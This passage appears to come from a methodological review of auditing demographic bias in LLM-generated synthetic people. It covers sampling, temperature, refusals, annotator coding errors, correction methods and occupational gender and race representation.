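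Access to earlier answers can also distort how variables relate to each other. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) used profiles of 2,000 European Social Survey respondents to generate their answers, either one or ten people per reply, and compared 171 correlations between the answers with those among the real respondents. With ten people per reply instead of one, the average error rose from 0.183 to 0.278 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.187 to 0.415 for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the increase came from exaggerated relationships. The average strength of a correlation was 0.193 among real people, 0.355 for Llama with one person per reply and 0.596 with ten.

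A second experiment identified earlier answers as a cause. Robinson gave the model nine completed people with identical demographic profiles and had it write the tenth. The experiment had two versions, which contained the same body mass index values and sitting times and differed only in how these were paired. In the first, heavier people spent more time sitting, and in the second they spent less. For Qwen, the correlation between the two variables among the tenth people was 0.963 in the first version and −0.670 in the second.

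In Robinson's tests, the distribution of each single variable was closer to the human one when ten people shared a reply than when each came from a separate call. For an audit of gaps, however, the relationships between variables matter more, particularly when the auditor wants to know how much of a gap arises through differences in education and income. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a test of random sampling, also found that models often returned the wrong number of values when asked for 1,024 at once, and that the first values in each batch did not follow the requested distribution. Generating one person per call avoids these problems and matches how most users ask for a character.

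### Choosing the people

When an audit needs a particular demographic mix, the auditor should draw the people outside the model. Stating the census shares in the prompt and letting the model choose each person's sex and race is simpler, but the results can miss those shares by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 short descriptions of a person in a coat, using a prompt that gave target shares, including 49.5% men and 20.0% Hispanic people. GPT-4o made 75.0% of its people men and none of them Hispanic, and Llama 4 Scout made 97.2% of its people women.

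Plečko drew 8,192 rows from each survey, choosing row *i* with probability

p(i) = w(i) / Σ w

where *w* is the survey weight. Take the earlier example of a survey that interviewed 500 younger and 500 older adults in a country where 30% of adults are younger. Each younger respondent has a weight of 0.6 and each older one 1.4, so the chance that a draw picks a younger person is 500 × 0.6 / 1,000, or 30%. The same respondent can come up more than once, and each time the model writes a new story. After the draw every row counts equally.

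The alternative is to use each respondent once and apply the weights to the finished stories. That also gives the right average but usually loses precision. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 862 instead of 1,000.

Drawing whole rows preserves the combinations of traits found in real respondents, so if minority respondents are younger, the minority characters are younger too. Keough instead gave every demographic combination the same number of patients. Half of the patients in each racial average were therefore transgender, which raised those averages 1.2 to 1.8 points above those for cisgender patients alone. An equal grid is useful for comparing combinations, but its averages don't describe a population unless the auditor reweights them. Plečko also sent the same rows to all ten models, so differences between models can't come from differences in the sample.

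### Temperature

Plečko's temperature of 1 and Keough's provider defaults are both defensible, but a lower temperature chosen to make results neater can hide a gap or create one. Suppose a single token decides whether a character uses marijuana, and at a temperature of 1 the probability is 30% in one group and 20% in the other. At 0.5 the rates become 15.5% and 5.9%, and near zero neither group has any users. If the probabilities are instead 55% and 45%, the 10-point gap grows to about 20 points at 0.5 and to 100 points near zero.

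Keough reran twelve demographic groups on each model at temperature 0. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and group, the default setting had put between 20% and 80% of the patients above the usual treatment threshold. At temperature 0, all the patients in each of those combinations fell on the same side of it. Very high temperatures have a different drawback, since at 1.5 many of Robinson's ten-person requests to Qwen failed validation.

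### Refusals and malformed outputs

Some calls return no usable person, and the share that fail can differ by group. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave 16 open models one of 15 personas and asked them to classify texts. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests with a Black persona and 12.3% with a White one, but only 4.3% with a male persona. Refusals were concentrated in certain models. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, while Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused much less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

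Outputs can also be fluent but unusable. When Lutz and colleagues used explicit labels in the third person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, compared with 0.2% for everyone else, even though the prompts were entirely in English. With names or an interview, the Hispanic figure fell to zero or close to it. An auditor who used the explicit third-person labels and discarded every non-English text would therefore have lost almost all the Hispanic personas.

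Missing stories can change the gap between groups. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 requests for each group, and 10% of the first group's requests and 1% of the second's produce no usable story. Among the usable stories, 30% of the first group and 20% of the second use marijuana, a gap of 10 points. If any of the missing people could have been users or non-users, the first group's rate across all 1,000 requests lies between 27% and 37%, and the second's between 19.8% and 20.8%. The gap could then be anywhere from 6.2 to 17.2 points.

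Repeating failed calls until the sample is full does not remove this uncertainty, because the stories a model completes may differ from those it refuses. One of Keough's models, GLM-4.7, needed 6,141 calls to produce 3,600 patients in one of the two versions. Suppressing refusals also changes the test. Keough told the models not to moralise and left out one item of a depression questionnaire to avoid triggering safety refusals. The auditor should report the number of attempts, refusals and malformed replies for each group, and give bounds like those above when the losses differ between groups.

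### How precise the gap is

With *n* people in each group and rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For rates of 30% and 20%, the margin of error is about 3.8 points with 1,000 people per group. It falls to 1.9 points with 4,096 per group, an even split of Plečko's 8,192 rows. Equal groups give nearly the best precision for a given total. If the first group had only 30% of the 8,192 rows, the margin would be 2.1 points. An auditor can get equal groups by drawing the same number of rows from each race, still in proportion to their weights.

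These margins apply to one wording of the prompt. Now suppose the auditor writes ten paraphrases and the gap differs between them with a standard deviation of 4 points, even before any sampling error. If the paraphrases are a fair sample of reasonable wordings, the margin for the average gap is

2.26 × √[(4² + s²)/10]

where *s* is the standard error, in points, of the gap within one paraphrase. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the auditor has only ten gaps from which to estimate the spread.

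| People per group under each paraphrase | Margin for one paraphrase | Margin for the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 4,096 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Beyond a few thousand people per paraphrase, generating more stories barely narrows the margin, so it is better to add paraphrases. Spreading 4,096 people per group over ten paraphrases gives a margin of about 3.6 points, while spreading them over 40 gives 2.3.

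The auditor still needs repeated draws under each wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* warns that with a single output per prompt, ordinary randomness can look like an effect of wording. The figure of 4 points is only an illustration. In Lutz and colleagues' data, rephrasing had a small effect while names and interviews had a large one, so results may differ by less than 4 points between close paraphrases and by more between formats. A pilot with a few hundred stories per wording would show which case applies.

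### What counts as one observation

Repeated replies to one description are not separate people, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating them as separate participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. This error is called pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) avoids it by separating the unit of observation, which is a single reply, from the unit of analysis, which is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. For a generated population, the right unit depends on the claim:

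| Claim about the gap | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|
| It occurs in this model under this prompt, for this population | One survey row, with repeated stories for the same row grouped together |
| It holds across reasonable wordings | The gap under one wording |
| It holds across models | The gap in one model |

The cost of choosing the wrong unit depends on how similar the replies to one prompt are. If ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt and *m* is the average number of replies per prompt, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

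1 + ρ(m − 1)

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used 8,830 replies to 350 prompts. Replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15. The replies therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

That formula applies to an average, and the gap between two groups can vary less from wording to wording. If both groups receive the same wordings, anything that raises both rates equally cancels out, leaving only variation in the gap itself. The ten-paraphrase calculation therefore starts from one gap per wording. This also avoids the standard corrections for clustered data, which *GYROval* describes as unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters.

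Plečko used one template for each survey, so the reported margins support the first claim in the table but not the second. Generating more stories would not support a claim about real people either. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) illustrate this in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* with an example in which the true rate is 40% and the model's rate is 60%. They deliberately used a wider interval than usual, but with about 18 or more simulated answers it no longer contained the true rate.

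## Extracting covariates from the generated text

Before an auditor can compute averages, the annotator has to turn each story into coded values. The annotator's mistakes enter the data along with the generator's output. If it misreads stories about one group more often than stories about another, it can create, hide or exaggerate a gap.

### One question per covariate

Plečko's example story is about Sarah, a White woman in her early thirties. The generator gave her a bachelor's degree or higher, an income of $50,000 to $74,999 and marijuana use in the last month. The annotator receives the story three times, each time with a question about one of these facts. For education, the prompt quotes the whole story, lists six options from A (eighth grade or less) to F (bachelor's or higher), and instructs the annotator to begin its answer with a letter.

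The software reads the probability that the annotator assigns to each letter as the next token, rather than a written answer, and records the most probable option. For Sarah, nearly all the probability should fall on F. If another character "took classes at a community college", the annotator might give 55% to D (some college, no degree), 40% to E (associate degree) and 5% to the rest. The software would then record D every time, so the coding adds no random noise. Sampling a letter from these probabilities would instead give D on some runs and E on others for the same story.

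The annotator can still assign the wrong code every time. If the generator uses that phrase for people who finished an associate degree, the annotator will understate their education in every such story, and a larger sample won't remove the error. If the phrase is more common in stories about Black characters, the annotator will understate their education more, on average, than other characters'. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors of this kind can bias an analysis even when accuracy is high. The highest-probability rule also discards the annotator's uncertainty, since a code with a probability of 55% is recorded the same way as one with 99%.

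Because the annotator sees the character's race, it may rely on its own association between race and schooling when a story is vague about education. An auditor can test for this by replacing names and racial labels with neutral placeholders in a sample of stories and checking whether the other codes change.

### What 140 checks can show

Plečko's human check of 140 story-variable pairs, about 14 from each of the ten audited models, also tested the annotator. Where the text was clear enough to code, the annotator agreed with the person 96.4% of the time, with about five disagreements. Allowing for sampling error, the overall agreement rate could be from about 91% to 98%.

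This is good evidence that the annotator usually extracts the correct values from these stories, but much weaker evidence about gaps between groups. All the pairs came from the drug-use data, at the stage where the model generated every variable, so the check didn't cover the diabetes or salary stories, or the stages where some facts came from the survey. If the pairs were spread evenly over the six variables, only about 23 concerned marijuana, across both racial groups. Plečko reports no error rates by group. Fourteen pairs are also too few to compare models, because an annotator that made no mistakes in 14 pairs could still have a true error rate of nearly 20%.

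Plečko used Llama 3.3 70B as the annotator, which is also one of the ten audited models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models used as judges can favour their own outputs and certain positions in a list. This annotator may have neither bias, but it would be easy to check by adding a second annotator from another developer and reversing the list of options.

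### Requiring evidence for each value

Zheng and colleagues used stricter rules in AP-Bench. For each demographic value, their annotator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to quote, word for word, an unbroken passage about the main character that supported it. It was not allowed to infer a value from a name, occupation, country, clothing or food. A sentence in which Maya leads an engineering review therefore leaves Maya's gender unspecified. If Lin interviews Omar and Omar says he is Buddhist, Lin's religion stays unspecified. Pronouns and words such as "mother" do count as evidence of gender.

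A program then checked the format and the quoted evidence. After retries, 46 of the 51,840 records still failed, and Zheng and colleagues kept them as failures instead of guessing.

The rules make one exception, for sexual orientation. When a text doesn't state it, the annotator may infer it from the genders of the character and a partner. The inference can be wrong, since a woman with a wife could be bisexual. But it supplied only 25 labels in the texts that were required to state demographics, and removing the ones that counted toward the scores barely changed the results.

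Similar rules would help with covariates such as income. If a story describes a surgeon but gives no salary, an annotator might code the surgeon's income as over $75,000. That would be correct for most real surgeons, but the auditor wants to know how the generator links jobs to pay, and this link comes from the annotator. Across many stories, such inferences could make occupation and income look more closely related than they are in the generated text.

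Evidence rules leave out some things that readers notice. Most readers would take Maya for a woman, and an audit of readers' impressions could reasonably record that. But that impression should be a separate variable, so that the auditor can distinguish what the text states from what someone inferred.

A label can be wrong even when the annotator has to supply a quotation. One author coded 432 AP-Bench texts without seeing the annotator's answers. Measured against those codes, the annotator's precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 0.905, and its recall (the share of the correct labels that it found) averaged 0.945. Zheng and colleagues then simulated further errors. When they moved 20% of labels to other categories, the models' overall scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 originally. Their conclusion that the models are far from the population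 targets still holds with errors of that size, but a finding that rests on a gap of a few percentage points might not.

### Values the text leaves out

A covariate value can be missing because the story doesn't mention the covariate, describes it ambiguously, or states something that fits none of the categories, or because the annotator fails. Zheng and colleagues report these cases separately. For race or ethnicity, 94.9% of GPT-5.6's texts had a usable value, 3.1% stated an identity outside the official categories, and 2.0% were annotation failures. An auditor might fix the annotation failures by running the annotator again, but identities outside the official categories require a decision about which categories to use.

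Plečko's education question has no "not stated" option, so the software assigns a level even to a story that never mentions schooling. The 4.9% of pairs that the human coder found inconclusive would still have received values. Adding the option is easy, but the auditor then has to decide how to handle the missing values.

Dropping stories that don't state a value is safe only if they resemble the stories that do. Suppose 30% of the first group and 20% of the second use marijuana, and the generator always mentions use but omits non-use for a fifth of non-users. With 1,000 stories per group, the auditor would count 300 users among 860 stated values in the first group (34.9%) and 200 among 840 in the second (23.8%), so the gap would grow from 10 points to 11.1. If the generator omitted non-use only in the second group, the gap would shrink to 6.2 points.

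Coding every blank as "no" would give the right answer in this example because only stories about non-users leave out marijuana, but it would fail if some stories about users did too. It is better to keep "not stated" as its own category, report how common it is in each group, and calculate the gap under the most extreme ways of filling the blanks, as with refused requests. How often a detail appears can also be a finding. If stories about one group mention drugs more often, whether to affirm or deny their use, readers will see that difference even if the rates of use are equal.

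For AP-Bench, Zheng and colleagues calculated how much a model's score could vary if its unusable outputs were assigned to official categories in the most and least favourable ways. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.597 across every combination with a usable target, and its possible scores ranged from 0.499 to 0.609. The range for Qwen3.7-Max, which had fewer unusable values, was narrower, from 0.577 to 0.601.

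### How coding errors change a gap

For a yes-or-no outcome, two error rates determine the damage. *Sensitivity* is the share of true users whom the annotator codes as users, and *specificity* is the share of true non-users whom it codes as non-users. If the true rate in a group is *p*, the rate the auditor observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 in both groups, a true rate of 30% is measured as 30.6% and a true rate of 20% as 21.4%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 9.2. Whenever both groups have the same error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.92 here. Such errors shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless the annotator is worse than chance.

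Unequal error rates can do more harm:

| True rates (first and second group) | Specificity (first and second group) | Observed rates | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 0.97 and 0.97 | 30.6% and 21.4% | 9.2 points |
| 30% and 20% | 0.97 and 0.92 | 30.6% and 25.4% | 5.2 points |
| 30% and 20% | 0.92 and 0.97 | 34.1% and 21.4% | 12.7 points |
| 20% and 20% | 0.97 and 0.92 | 21.4% and 25.4% | −4.0 points |

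In the second row, a drop in specificity from 0.97 to 0.92 in one group almost halves the measured gap. In the last row, the same drop creates an apparent gap where none exists. With equal numbers in each group, overall accuracy is 96.5% in the first row and 94.5% in the second. A check of 140 pairs could not reliably distinguish these two accuracies, and both are compatible with Plečko's result.

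Crayton found the same problem in data from six models. The models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that put more or less pressure on them to answer. An automatic scorer recorded whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

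In 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher under a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral prompt. When a second language model labelled the same replies, the difference fell to 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction. Crayton's reference labels came from a model, not a person. With only 48 replies per prompt, the variation in false-positive rates was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that a comparison can depend on which model labels the replies, but it doesn't show which model was right.

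### Errors in published-style analyses

Labeling errors by language models can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with 18 models, tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each result with the one obtained from human labels. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. When human labels did show a significant difference, it disappeared with GPT-4o's labels in 32% of cases and changed direction in another 4%. The average of these two error rates, 26% and 36%, is about 31%.

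Every model in that study is now well behind the best available, and classifying political ideology is harder than finding a stated degree. The error rate was as low as 5% for detecting humour. High accuracy did not guarantee a low error rate, however, since on one task an F1 of 0.96 came with an error rate of 16%. The results also depended heavily on the annotating model and its prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human data, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. An auditor should therefore choose the annotating model and its prompt before looking at the gaps, and report any others tried.

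The kind of error can matter more than its frequency. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug trial in which the drug's true effect on a side effect was a regression coefficient of 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mostly in treated patients, and gave 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed them mostly in untreated patients, and gave 1.43.

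They also rescored essays from a real trial of a school literacy programme. Human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones didn't produce the closest estimate of the effect. An audit therefore needs to validate the gap itself as well as the individual codes.

### Correcting a gap with hand-coded stories

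An auditor can estimate the effect of coding errors by having people code a random subsample of stories from each group. The oldest correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, rearranges the formula for the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second group in the example, this is (0.254 − 0.08) / 0.87, or 20%. The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If the auditor pooled them, the corrected gap would be 5.8 points instead of 10. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies one pair of error rates, estimated from 164 hand-coded cases, to 65,704 cases, and acknowledges that this assumes the rates are constant. In an audit of group differences, that assumption would rule out the differences in error rates between groups that the auditor needs to examine.

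*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the average of the annotator's codes over a large set of stories and subtracts the average error found in the hand-coded ones:

corrected rate = average machine code − average of (machine code − hand code)

In the second group the annotator overstates use by 5.4 points, so the corrected rate is 25.4% − 5.4 points, or 20% again. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the machine codes and can be even more precise.

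The next table applies their formulas to the example with unequal specificity. It assumes that each group has 4,000 stories coded only by machine and another 200 coded by both a machine and a person.

| Method | Gap it estimates on average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine codes only | 5.2 points | ±2.0 |
| Hand codes only | 10 points | ±8.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separately by group | 10 points | ±5.5 |
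| Prediction-powered inference | 10 points | ±4.9 |

The machine codes alone give the narrowest margin of error, but their estimate is wrong. Prediction-powered inference is about as precise as hand-coding alone would be with 580 stories per group. With 1,000 hand-coded stories per group, its margin would fall to 2.8 points.

*Design-based supervised learning* extends the idea to regressions, where the auditor might adjust a gap for age or sex. In its simplest form, it replaces each machine code with

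adjusted code = machine code + (hand code − machine code) / π

for the stories that a person has checked, where π is the probability that a story was selected for checking. All other stories keep their machine codes. Suppose each story had a 5% chance of selection, and the annotator coded a non-user as a user (1 instead of 0). If that story is selected, its adjusted code is 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. This looks absurd for one person, but it offsets the 19 similar errors that, on average, nobody checked. The auditor then runs the regression on the adjusted codes.

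Because the method uses known selection probabilities, the auditor can check more stories from a small group, or more vague ones. Oversampling hard cases gives misleading estimates unless the auditor adjusts for those probabilities. For one prompt in Crayton's study, the scorer's precision was 95.8% in the balanced sample but 66.7% in a sample enriched with difficult replies.

These corrections can't make up for too few hand-coded texts. Crayton tried a Rogan–Gladen correction with 48 checked replies per prompt. It reduced an 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts code 5% to 10% of the texts. Five percent of Plečko's 8,192 stories would be about 200 per group for one model, which gives a margin of about five points in the example. The number of hand-coded stories in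 each group is a better guide than the percentage.

Tests of these methods have given mixed results. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports cases where both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning beat the expert labels alone. But on one misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone at every sample size. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected gap whose confidence interval includes zero may therefore mean only that the auditor needs more hand-coded texts.

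All these methods also assume that the hand codes are correct, which is least safe for vague stories. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts' agreement with one another fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models coded differently. Having two people code each story independently would show which stories people disagree on, and "ambiguous" may be the most accurate code for those.

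Correcting the outcome doesn't correct errors in the other variables. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for outcomes that researchers read from text, not for explanatory variables. In an audit like Plečko's, education and income come from the same stories as marijuana use. If the annotator misreads income more often for one group, adjusting for income will misstate how much of the gap it accounts for, even if marijuana use is always coded correctly. Researchers should therefore hand-code the mediators as well as the outcome in their sample, and calculate error rates for each group.

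## Measuring who appears when demographics are left open

When the prompt leaves demographics to the generator, the auditor first counts who appears. In *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) counted more than 1.5 million generated workers in 41 US occupations. A later version, *Generating the Modal Worker*, appeared at the FAccT conference in 2026. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium returned each worker as seven labelled fields, including gender and ethnicity, so the audit needed no annotator. The audit compared the generated workers with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for 2023, which limited the comparison to two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

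### Percentage-point differences

The simplest measure is a group's share of the generated workers minus its share of the real ones. Averaged over occupations and models, the difference was −31 percentage points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers.

These averages count every occupation equally, regardless of its size, and the results vary widely between occupations. All four models made nearly 100% of housekeepers Hispanic, about 48 points above the real share. Mistral's Hispanic share was 90 points too high among nurses, and its Asian share was 87 points too high among biologists. A small difference can also matter more than a large one. Black workers hold about 11% of jobs in the median occupation, so a nine-point drop removes most of them. White workers can lose 31 points and still be a large group.

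Part of the White shortfall arises because most Hispanic workers also count as White in the official statistics. The models could give a worker more than one label but did so for fewer than 1% of profiles, so a generated Hispanic worker almost never adds to the White total. If every person had a single label in both sources, the four average differences would sum to about zero. They sum to −11, which suggests that a third or more of the White shortfall comes from double counting in the benchmark. An auditor could avoid this problem by using a benchmark that separates non-Hispanic White workers from Hispanic ones.

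### Top-category share and entropy

A comparison with the workforce doesn't show how varied the generated workers are. The *top-category share* is the share held by the most common category, so an occupation with 80% men and 20% women scores 0.80. Entropy, which an earlier section used to compare distributions, takes every category into account. For the same occupation it is

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

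An even split between two genders gives 1 bit, the maximum. A 99/1 split gives 0.08 bits, and a population with one gender gives zero. Neither measure shows which group is larger, since a population that is 99% women scores the same as one that is 99% men.

Auditors have to calculate both measures within each occupation. A model that wrote only female nurses and only male electricians, in equal numbers, would have a gender entropy of 1 bit overall but zero within each occupation.

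Van der Linden and colleagues found very little gender variety within occupations. They measured the larger gender's share in each occupation, and the median across the 41 occupations ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, depending on the model. Even at 0.89, the entropy is 0.50 bits, compared with 0.94 bits for an occupation where women hold 36% of the jobs. Race varied more between models but was still more concentrated than in the real workforce.

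Models also generate a narrow range of people when the prompt names no occupation. *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025) had four models each complete a demographic questionnaire 200 times as a person living in the United States, at a temperature of 1. This produced only 7 distinct questionnaires from Gemma 3, 10 from GPT-4o mini, 22 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 75 from OLMo 2. Every respondent was White and born in the United States. Counting distinct questionnaires is useful because it detects repeated combinations of answers, which measuring the entropy of each answer separately can miss.

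### What a gap means under modal generation

Modal generation changes how an auditor should read a difference from labour statistics. Suppose a model always writes a woman when women are the majority in an occupation, and a man otherwise. The difference in women's share is +45 points in an occupation that is 55% female but only +5 points in one that is 95% female, although the model follows the same rule in both. If women's share of the first occupation fell to 49%, the difference would jump to −49 points.

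For a model like this, the difference depends mostly on how balanced the real occupation is. An auditor who ranked occupations by their differences would find the most "bias" in the most balanced jobs. The difference is also a poor measure of how strongly the model associates the job with women, because even a slight association could produce 100% women. It would be more accurate to report that the model's typical worker in this occupation is a woman, and to count how often the typical worker does not belong to the occupation's real majority.

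In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real gender majority. Gemini, for example, generated mostly female software developers and engineers, although men hold most of those jobs.

The wording may be partly responsible, since a request for "a profile" can be read as a request for a typical worker. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest comparing prompts for "a typical" engineer and "a random" engineer, but they tested only one wording.

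Modal output also complicates their finding on pay. In the official statistics, men earned $7,592 a year more than women in the median occupation. This gap was zero in three of the four models, although the paper's appendix gives zero for all four. The models may avoid unequal pay, or they may attach one standard salary to each job regardless of who holds it. The comparison also covers only occupations in which a model generated both women and men. Even with equal pay within occupations, the generated women can earn less on average if, for example, the housekeepers are all women and the electricians all men.

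### Separating a shift from exaggeration

A model might add women to every occupation, or it might push each occupation further toward its existing majority. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two with a regression across occupations:

ln[g / (1 − g)] = α + β(x − m)

Here *g* is women's share of the generated workers in an occupation, *x* is their share of the real workers, and *m* is the median real share, about 36%. The left side is the log-odds of *g*, a scale that keeps the predicted share between 0 and 1. The intercept α measures the *shift* by giving the generated share when the real share is 36%. The slope β measures *exaggeration*, or how fast the generated share rises with the real one.

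The coefficients are easier to read as percentages. These are the shares of women that the published regressions predict:

| Women among real workers | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | Four models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| 36% | 47% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 88% | 51% | 73% |
| 80% | Nearly 100% | 89% | 99% |

GPT-4 strongly exaggerates gender differences between occupations. It generates almost no women in occupations where they are a small minority, and mostly women where the real split is even. Gemini's curve stays much closer to the real workforce, but it describes the average pattern and can miss exceptions, such as Gemini's mostly female software developers.

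The paper treats a slope of 1 as parity with the workforce, which would be correct if both sides of the equation were in log-odds. Because *x* is an ordinary share, a model that copied the workforce exactly would have a slope of at least 4. In the paper's unweighted regressions, the slopes are 10.1 for GPT-4, 9.6 for Mistral and 11.5 for DeepSeek, so the finding of exaggeration still holds for these models. Gemini's slope is 4.7, with a standard error of 0.9, so its data are compatible with no exaggeration.

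For Black workers, the shift outweighs every other effect. In an occupation with the median real share of about 11%, the pooled regression predicts a generated share of 0.3%. The paper classifies this pattern as "stereotype reduction" because the generated share barely rises as the real share rises. The name is misleadingly positive, because the generated share stays flat only by staying close to zero, with security guards and bus drivers among the few exceptions.

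### Are women over- or underrepresented?

Van der Linden and colleagues report that women are modestly overrepresented on average, but in their pooled regression, women are 6.1 points below their real share at the median occupation.

Both results can be true of the same data. In a hypothetical set of five occupations, women hold 5%, 20%, 36%, 60% and 80% of the real jobs, and a model gives them 0%, 0%, 30%, 100% and 100%. The model underrepresents women by six points in the middle occupation but overrepresents them by 5.8 points on average, because the excess in the last two occupations outweighs the shortfall in the other three. The audit's pooled curve has a similar shape. It crosses the line of equality when women's real share is about 39%, only three points above the share at which the regression measures the shift. At a real share of 50%, women are overrepresented by 23 points.

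The paper's explanation reconciles the average with the median, but it doesn't explain why the pooled result disagrees with most of the individual models. At the same median occupation, women are overrepresented by 10.7 points in GPT-4, 9.1 in DeepSeek and 6.9 in Mistral, and underrepresented by 7.6 in Gemini. The average of the four is about +5, and it would still be positive if DeepSeek were given less weight for its smaller sample.

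The regression method is the most likely cause. The main results use a "robust" regression, which gives less weight to occupations that would otherwise have a large influence on the curve. For Gemini, it predicts 28% women at the median occupation. The ordinary regression predicts 37%, slightly above the real share, and so does a version that drops the occupations with the highest and lowest real shares. The robust regression may be giving less weight to the occupations in which Gemini reverses the real majority, though the published coefficients aren't enough to confirm this.

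The significance tests are also inconclusive. Gemini's intercept has a standard error of 0.247 in the ordinary regression and 0.005 in the robust one. An error as small as 0.005 is hard to justify with 41 occupations and suggests that thousands of near-identical profiles were treated as independent evidence. The published p-values also match a test of whether the predicted share differs from 50%, but the relevant comparison is with 36%.

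The paper therefore doesn't resolve the contradiction. The −6.1 figure depends too much on one method to support a claim that the models underrepresent women. The ordinary regressions estimate that all four models overrepresent women at the median occupation, although the difference for Gemini is well within the margin of error.

Other audits also find that models overrepresent women relative to the workforce, though the ranking of occupations by share of women still largely follows stereotypes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. On average, men's share of characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the model.

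Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the order with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the statistics, but the difference was small for GPT-4o, which put about 78% of occupation pairs in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the statistics. The statistics also give a single figure for some distinct jobs, such as writer and author, which may lower their match with the models' order. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the models preserve a gendered order than that they follow stereotypes instead of the workforce.

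Training can increase the share of women without changing that order. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed one small open model, OLMo 3 7B, from its base version through three further stages of training. Its prompts stated an occupation and whether the person had a degree, and left gender open. By the final stage, the odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) were 3.14 times those in the base model. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises a 50% share of women to 76% but a 2% share to only 6%, so carpenters, for example, can remain almost entirely male.

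The final model generated women at rates above their workforce share in all but the most male-dominated of the 15 occupations. Most of the rise came at the first training stage, which multiplied the odds of a woman appearing by 2.31. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether later stages added more. The training examples for the first stage don't explain the rise, because most of their mentions of these occupations referred to men.

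### Personality answers as the prompt

Demographics can also change sharply when the prompt mentions neither a job nor a group. In *The Personality Trap*, five models received 826 completed personality questionnaires, one at a time, and invented a person to match each. GPT-4o had produced the questionnaires from the demographic profile of a real sample that was 79% female. The models did not reproduce that proportion. Given the same answers, GPT-3.5 made 91% of its characters women, GPT-4o made 26% women, and Llama 3.2 3B made none.

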